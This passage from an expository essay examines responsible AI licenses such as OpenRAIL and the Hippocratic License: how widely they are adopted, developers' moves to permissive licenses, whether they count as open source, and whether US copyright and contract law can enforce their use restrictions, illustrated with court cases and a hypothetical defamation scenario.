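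McDuff and colleagues also compared 77 clauses from seven licenses and sorted them into 22 types. Nearly all the licenses deal with discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, and most protect privacy in some way. Only some restrict medical or military uses. They concluded that developers needed a standard set of clauses with some room for choice, since a robot needs different rules from a chatbot.

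The RAIL Initiative built a license generator on that plan. It puts 10 mandatory clauses in every license and offers 15 optional ones, which allow 32,768 different combinations. Stallman's argument about accumulating restrictions therefore applies here too. The 10 shared clauses reduce the problem, but anyone who combines two models would probably have to obey the restrictions of both.

McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) reported in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* that people made 308 licenses with the generator in its first 14 months, excluding obvious tests. About half of the users customized their clauses. The most popular choice was the research-only license, which is not an OpenRAIL. Some of the generated licenses may not have been used, and 308 is tiny compared with the number of models on Hugging Face.

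The same study looked at 1.7 million models there and found RAILs on 12.1 percent and open source licenses on 61.5 percent. These must be percentages of the almost 650,000 models that had a license, because 61.5 percent of 1.7 million would be more than a million. That means about 79,000 models had a RAIL.

The two studies count RAILs differently. The first counted Meta's Llama 2 separately, although its license also contains use restrictions, while the second treats all licenses with use restrictions as RAILs. Adding Llama 2's 3,566 repositories to the earlier count raises the share for January 2024 from 24 to 26 percent. With or without them, RAILs' share fell by about half in a little over a year. The number of models under RAILs nearly doubled, but the number under other licenses grew much faster. McDuff and colleagues describe RAIL adoption as increasing, which is true of the number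 of models but not of the share.

The RAIL Initiative has also tried to standardize the licenses through the IEEE, an engineering association that sets technical standards. A working group began developing IEEE 2840, a standard for responsible AI licensing, in January 2020, and the IEEE had published it by the time of the 2025 study. McDuff and colleagues hoped the standard would make license wording more consistent and adoption easier to track. It was published after some developers had already begun moving to ordinary open source licenses.

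### Moves away from use restrictions

The Chinese company DeepSeek restricted the use of its V3 model but released its later reasoning model, R1, under the permissive MIT License. The Allen Institute for AI also dropped the use restrictions on Dolma, a collection of text for training language models. It switched to an open data license because the restrictions had made it harder to release its OLMo models, which it trained on Dolma, under the permissive Apache 2.0 license.

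License texts from Stability AI, the company behind later versions of Stable Diffusion, suggest that it moved from a shared license to its own terms. Its *CreativeML Open RAIL++-M License* (2022) was another OpenRAIL, dated three months after the first. In December 2023, the company issued a license for non-commercial research with an acceptable use policy that it could update (Stability AI, 2023). Because such a policy can change, users cannot be sure that a permitted use will still be permitted next year. A community license followed in July 2024 (Stability AI, 2024). This history does not fit well with the account of McDuff and colleagues, who write that Stable Diffusion went from a RAIL to an open source license and back again.

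Lists of forbidden uses have become less common among the leading models whose weights anyone can download in 2026. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* had required users of its Gemma models to follow a separate policy on prohibited uses. In April 2026, Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announced the first Gemma models under Apache 2.0, partly so that developers could build without having "to navigate prescriptive terms of service". DeepSeek released the weights and code of its V4 model under the MIT License.

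Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, wrote its own license for Kimi K3, which it released in July 2026. The license requires users to obey the law but does not list any harmful uses. Its other conditions protect Moonshot's business. A company that sells access to language models needs a separate agreement before it uses K3 commercially if its group takes in more than $20 million in a year. Products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name. Willison (2026) points out in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that Moonshot calls the model "open weight" and does not claim that it is open source.

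Moonshot tried to limit what its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, can do. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material on cyberattacks from the training data, which Moonshot says reduced the model's hacking skills. This kind of limit is harder for a criminal to get around than a license, which they can ignore.

Developers have several reasons to drop use restrictions. McDuff and colleagues point to uncertainty about clauses that no court has tested and that differ between licenses. Google's announcement suggests that familiar terms also help attract developers. The companies may still worry about misuse, and Moonshot evidently does.

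### Whether OpenRAIL counts as open

Ehmke argued for a time that her license met the Open Source Definition. The RAIL Initiative never disputed the term with the OSI, and it states in its FAQ that "THESE ARE NOT OPEN SOURCE LICENSES". It still calls them "open" because anyone may reuse, adapt, share and sell the work outside the restricted uses. It compares the pass-down clause to copyleft, and it tells developers who think an open source license suits them better to use one.

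Outside the open source movement, some people see a license's restrictions as an advantage. PEReN, a French government center that advises digital regulators, prefers models that are highly open but have a license "which does not allow unethical usage".

The OSI rejects that combination. Its Open Source AI Definition, released in October 2024, applies freedom 0 to AI, so people must be free to use a system for any purpose. McDuff and colleagues believe the OSI began work on a definition partly because use restrictions were spreading. The definition also requires developers to release the weights, the code for training and testing the model and, where possible, the training data. Most models under permissive licenses such as Apache or MIT don't qualify because their developers publish little besides the weights. BLOOM's use restrictions would disqualify it no matter how much its developers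 published.

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, exempts providers of free and open source general-purpose models from some documentation duties, unless the model poses a systemic risk. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude models from the exemption if their licenses allow only research or require a separate commercial license for certain uses. But the guidelines leave some room for safety terms that bar uses that pose a serious risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the terms are proportionate and do not discriminate.

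That is more lenient than the OSI's position, but it does not clearly cover every OpenRAIL. A ban on exploiting children should be acceptable. BLOOM's ban on all medical advice would be harder to defend as proportionate, because it makes no exception for cases where a doctor checks the results. Kimi K3's license has no list of forbidden uses, but it would probably not qualify either, because it requires a separate agreement from large companies.

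## Whether the restrictions can be enforced

Suppose a university lab in California releases a language model under an OpenRAIL with the same terms as BLOOM's. A software company fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on its own examples so that it writes better advertising. The company uploads its version to Hugging Face under the MIT License, without the use restrictions, and sells access to it through a website. A landlord with an account on the website uses the model to write forty reviews that falsely accuse a former tenant, a dentist, of injuring patients.

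The company has broken the pass-down clause, and the landlord has done something the lab's license forbids. The dentist can sue the landlord for defamation with or without the license. The license makes a difference only if it gives her or the lab another claim and one of them finds out that the lab's model was involved.

### Finding out

The dentist will notice the reviews but can't tell from the text which model wrote them. The lab might find the company's upload if it still names the original model, but it can't see what customers type into the company's website. McDuff and colleagues wrote in 2025 that tools for tracking adherence to these licenses are "severely lacking". Scanners can detect that a project uses a restricted model but are much worse at detecting what the project uses it for. McDuff and colleagues suggest a channel for public complaints and point to research on watermarks,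 which are hidden marks in a model's output. A watermark might link the reviews to the lab if it survived the fine-tuning.

Many people drop licenses as the company did. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about 2 million models on Hugging Face, looked at how licenses change between a model and the versions derived from it. Google's earlier Gemma license required anyone who shared a modified version to include a copy of the agreement. When people changed the license on a modified version, they most often switched to Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which restricts use.

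In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) followed models one step further, into software. They searched GitHub for Python code that names any of 9,112 popular models and kept the roughly 136,000 projects whose code appears to run one. In 35.5 percent of the links between a model and a project, the project used a permissive license that left out restrictive terms from the model's license. Projects kept licenses written for AI models, the category that contains the use restrictions, in only 0.4 percent of cases.

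Some of the projects in that 99.6 percent may not have broken a license. Many contain only a line of code that fetches the model from Hugging Face, where the original license is still posted, so they may not distribute the model at all. Developers can also put their own code under a different license if they include the model's terms. But Jewitt and colleagues scanned each project's license and notice files, where the next user would look, and rarely found the restrictions there. Their software could suggest a compatible license for 86.4 percent of the conflicts in applications, so most of these developers could probably have complied easily if they had checked.

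### Whether anyone accepted the terms

Once the lab has found the company, it needs a legal claim. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) examines the possible claims under US law. Courts generally enforce terms that a user had to click to accept, but generally not terms that are only posted on a website. Meta and Stability AI now require a click before anyone downloads models from their official pages, but other people repost the same models on pages that require no agreement, sometimes without the license.

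The lab has a contract with the company if it required a click to accept the license, but probably not if the company downloaded a reposted copy. The company removed the lab's terms, so the landlord never saw them and has promised the lab nothing. By breaking the pass-down clause, the company also prevented any contract between the lab and the company's customers. The Hippocratic License 3.0, as reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB, declares that anyone who uses the software is a licensee, but this cannot create an agreement with someone who has never seen the license.

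Under copyright law, by contrast, someone who copies a protected work without permission infringes the copyright even if they have never read the license.

### Conditions that have nothing to do with copying

The leading US case on conditions in free licenses is *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, which the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit decided in 2008. Robert Jacobsen ran a project that wrote free software for controlling model trains. Matthew Katzer's company copied some of its files into a commercial product and left out the authors' names and copyright notices, which the license required. The trial court treated these duties as contractual promises (covenants) and refused an injunction ordering the company to stop. The Federal Circuit disagreed. The license allowed copying "provided that" the copier met its terms, and the court held that these words created conditions, so breaking them could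 be copyright infringement even though the software was free.

This helps the lab against the company. BLOOM's license also allows distribution "provided that" the distributor meets certain conditions, including passing on the use restrictions. The lab could ask a court to order the company to withdraw its version or restore the terms, but it might not get the order quickly. When Jacobsen's case went back to the trial court, the judge again refused a preliminary injunction, this time because Jacobsen had not produced evidence of actual harm. Katzer settled in 2010 and agreed to pay $100,000.

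The ban on defamation is harder to enforce through copyright. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, held that breaking a license term is infringement only if the term has some connection to a right that copyright reserves to the owner. Blizzard, the publisher of the computer game *World of Warcraft*, forbade players to use bots, programs that play the game automatically, and MDY sold one. Blizzard argued that players who used the bot lost their permission to copy the game into their computers' memory, and therefore infringed its copyright with MDY's help. The court rejected this argument, reasoning that it would let a publisher turn any conduct it disliked into infringement by making permission depend on avoiding that conduct.

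Under *MDY*, a ban on defamation is probably enforceable only as a contract, even if the license clearly labels it a condition. The Hippocratic License's rule on equal pay has the same problem, because paying women less than men does not involve copying the software. In California, Mira, the programmer whose license forbids tracking people, would also have a weaker infringement claim against the detective agency than the word "condition" suggests.

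She could try to draft around the ruling by limiting the copying. Many licenses permit copying only for noncommercial purposes, and hers could permit it only for purposes other than tracking people. The agency would then have made its forty copies for a purpose the license did not cover. A court might accept this argument, or it might decide that it is Blizzard's argument in different words. Courts outside the Ninth Circuit are also free to disagree with *MDY*. None of this would help the lab against the landlord, who used a website and never copied the model.

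### Copyright in model weights

The lab's case so far depends on it owning a copyright. That is safe to assume for ordinary software, because programmers write the code, but Henderson and Lemley think that model weights are probably not protected by copyright in most cases.

US copyright requires a human author. A lab's researchers choose the training data and the method, but a largely automated and partly random process sets the individual weights. Henderson and Lemley compare this with images made from a written prompt. The Copyright Office likens the prompt to instructions given to a commissioned artist, which do not make the customer the author. Copyright law also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are arguably a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

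Courts extend copyright to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though people can't normally read it. Henderson and Lemley argue that weights are different, because a compiler translates object code from text that a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote an earlier version of the weights. They also doubt that a developer could rely on copyright in its selection of training data, because most of the selection is automatic and a model is rarely similar enough to its training data to count as a version of it. Copyright probably does protect the code released with a model, but users can run the weights with other software.

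Henderson and Lemley present this as a prediction about what courts will decide. If they are right, the company never needed the lab's permission, and the lab can't rely on *Jacobsen*. The Hippocratic License has a stronger legal basis here than RAILs that cover only weights, although far more projects use RAILs.

### What contract law leaves

If the company clicked to accept the license, the lab can still sue for breach of contract. The company would probably argue preemption, the rule that federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. The rule can apply even to material that has no copyright, because otherwise a contract could grant rights that Congress chose to withhold.

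Courts disagree about when federal copyright law overrides a contract claim. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit held that an ordinary two-party contract is not equivalent to copyright, and many courts follow it. The Second Circuit took a stricter view in a 2022 ruling on a suit by the lyrics website Genius, which accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court held that its contract claim only duplicated a copyright claim. In 2024 a federal judge in California rejected X's attempt to enforce its terms against a company that copied public posts, finding that X was creating its own private copyright system.

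Henderson and Lemley think use restrictions are more likely to survive than bans on building a competing product. A ban on impersonation, for example, protects privacy rather than just controlling copying. By the same reasoning, the pass-down clause is vulnerable because it controls redistribution. Its connection to copying strengthens the lab's copyright claim but weakens its contract claim. The ban on defamation has less to do with copying, so the lab's copyright claim is weaker and its contract claim stronger, but the landlord who broke the ban has no contract with the lab.

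Even if the lab won, it might gain little, because it gave its model away and probably lost no money. A court might order the company to restore the terms, but that would not remove the reviews. Federal anti-hacking law is unlikely to help. Henderson and Lemley conclude that after the Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), misusing a lawfully obtained model is not hacking, even if the user removes its safety filter.

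Large AI companies can afford such a lawsuit better than a university can, but winning one could hurt them. Many train models on web pages whose terms forbid it, and the website owners could cite a ruling that enforced the companies' own terms. In 2025 Henderson and Lemley wrote that some platforms had suspended accounts, but no model developer had sought damages or an injunction for a breach of its terms. The Organization for Ethical Source likewise acknowledges that no court has tested version 3.0 of its license, and describes some clauses as "more experimental than others".

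### Claims by the people harmed

The dentist has a stronger motive to sue than the lab does, but she owns no copyright in the model, so she would have to rely on the contract between the lab and the company. Orrick's *Open Source Software Licenses* (2023) defines a third-party beneficiary as someone who benefits from a contract without being a party to it. The California Supreme Court held in *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019) that such a person can sue only if helping them was a motivating purpose of the contract and the lawsuit fits the parties' aims.

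The dentist could argue that a ban on defamation exists to protect people like her. The company could reply that the lab wanted to protect its own reputation, and that the license does not mention lawsuits by outsiders.

A California case raises a similar question. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit, bought a Vizio television in 2018 and found that it contained software under the GPL. It asked for the source code, was dissatisfied with what it received, and sued Vizio in 2021 as a customer, since it had not written the software. DLA Piper's *SFC v. Vizio survives motion for summary judgment on third-party beneficiary issue* (2024) reports that in December 2023 the court allowed the case to continue and held that copyright law did not preempt the contract claim.

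The court has been less clear about whether a customer can sue as a third-party beneficiary. Software Freedom Conservancy's *Judge Issues Tentative Ruling in Favor of SFC* describes a provisional ruling that Vizio had made a direct contract with the nonprofit when an employee requested the code. The judge provisionally rejected the third-party argument, mainly on procedural grounds. The February 2026 order settled neither point. According to Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source* (2026), the judge left both to a jury because the evidence conflicted about the license's purpose and about who had requested the code and when. In June 2026, Torque News reported that the trial was scheduled for August 10 to 19.

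Even a complete victory for the Software Freedom Conservancy would help the dentist only a little. The GPL requires distributors to offer source code to people who receive the software. The nonprofit received the software inside the television, but the dentist received nothing from the company or the lab. A California trial court's verdict also would not bind other courts.

#### The claim in the Hippocratic License

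The Hippocratic License 3.0 expressly gives victims a legal claim, which Corporate Accountability Lab's *Hippocratic License 3.0 (HL 3.0)* calls perhaps the license's "most unique element". The licensee accepts a duty of care toward everyone its supply chain directly affects. If the licensee or one of its suppliers violates an ethical standard, the people harmed may sue the licensee under negligence law, even if the licensee was not directly responsible, and may also seek an injunction.

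Wording this explicit should be strong evidence that the contract was meant to benefit them. A worker injured in a factory that supplies the supermarket chain would have at least an arguable case if the chain had accepted the license. The worker would normally still have to prove that a breach of the duty caused the injury. It is also uncertain whether a court would hold a company liable in negligence for its suppliers' actions on the basis of a software license.

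The dentist would probably have no claim even if the lab had used this license. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights protects honor and reputation in the same article as privacy, but version 3.0 of the license includes only the part about privacy, family, home and correspondence.

A company that faced such a claim would probably ask the court to strike out the standard it had broken. But under the license, if a court finds one of the ethical standards unenforceable, "all rights in the Software granted to Licensee" become void. A supermarket chain that persuaded a judge that the rule on paid holidays was too vague would therefore lose its rights to the software. The Organization for Ethical Source says in its FAQ that the rest of the license would remain intact, but that is true only when a court strikes out most other clauses, not an ethical standard.

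The clause discourages challenges, but its wording puts other licensees at risk, because it does not require a licensee to have taken part in the case. On a literal reading, a charity that had obeyed every standard could lose its rights because another user of the same software had gone to court.

### Removal by a platform, and a breach by an army

The lab's quickest remedy may be to ask Hugging Face to remove the advertising company's upload, which requires no ruling on copyright. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) reports that Hugging Face removed models relating to China's leader, Xi Jinping, in 2022 and 2023, including one called "XiJinPing Singing". Its staff cited a section of the underlying project's license, and Hugging Face later said that the rights holder had requested the removal. A license can help to remove a model without a lawsuit, but the model removed may be a joke about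 a powerful man. Removing the upload would also leave the advertising company's own website running.

The best-known breach of a model's use restrictions involved Meta's Llama. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them at the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted a Llama model for military intelligence work, although Meta's terms prohibited military uses. Meta said that the use was unauthorized and broke its policy, but also that one outdated model mattered little given how much China was spending on AI. The researchers already had the weights, so Meta could not take the model away from them. Days after the report, Meta announced that it would let US agencies and defense contractors use Llama for national security.

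### Users who ignore the license

Stallman doubted that license terms would restrain a government, and the Llama case supports him. US law also limits copyright suits against governments. If the federal government infringes a developer's copyright, the developer can sue it only for money, so no court could order ICE to stop using a program on that ground. The same rule covers contractors that act for the government with its consent, so if Palantir copied a library for ICE on those terms, the developer could claim compensation but could not stop the work. Since *Allen v. Cooper* (2020), developers generally cannot sue US states for copyright damages unless the state consents.

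Supporters of these licenses can accept all this and still argue, as Ehmke did about Palantir, that company lawyers will refuse the software and the company will have to pay for a replacement. This can happen even if the license is unenforceable, as long as the lawyers can't rule out a lawsuit. The Free Software Foundation reasoned this way about the ban on evil in the JSON License. The uncertainty may even suit licensors, since a court ruling against one of them would remove the doubt that makes lawyers cautious.

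There is good evidence that this friction exists, such as IBM's letters to Crockford, but less evidence that it deters the people the restrictions are meant to stop. Meta's announcement suggests that American defense contractors took the ban seriously enough to need an exception, while the Chinese researchers went ahead without one. The landlord has no lawyers to warn him against breaking the license. Henderson and Lemley write that restrictive terms can also discourage researchers who study AI models in good faith.

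Another defense of these licenses is that they state a norm. Public pressure changed Chef's policy on ICE without any use restriction, but a restriction would have let protesters point to a specific broken rule. Such norms can also influence legislation. California's AI Transparency Act requires models to come with certain responsible-use terms.

Companies can also point to their licenses when governments consider regulation. When a US government agency asked in 2024 whether openly released models could harm people's rights and safety in areas such as health care and housing, Meta cited the high-risk uses that its Llama 2 policy prohibits. Henderson and Lemley warn policymakers not to rely on such terms before courts have tested them, and prefer statutes that prohibit the harmful uses directly. A suit filed in San Francisco in August 2024 shows how that can work. The suit, in the name of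 the people of California, was over websites that used altered open models to make intimate images of people without their consent. It relied on the state's unfair competition law, so nobody had to prove that the operators had accepted a license or that anyone owned the weights.
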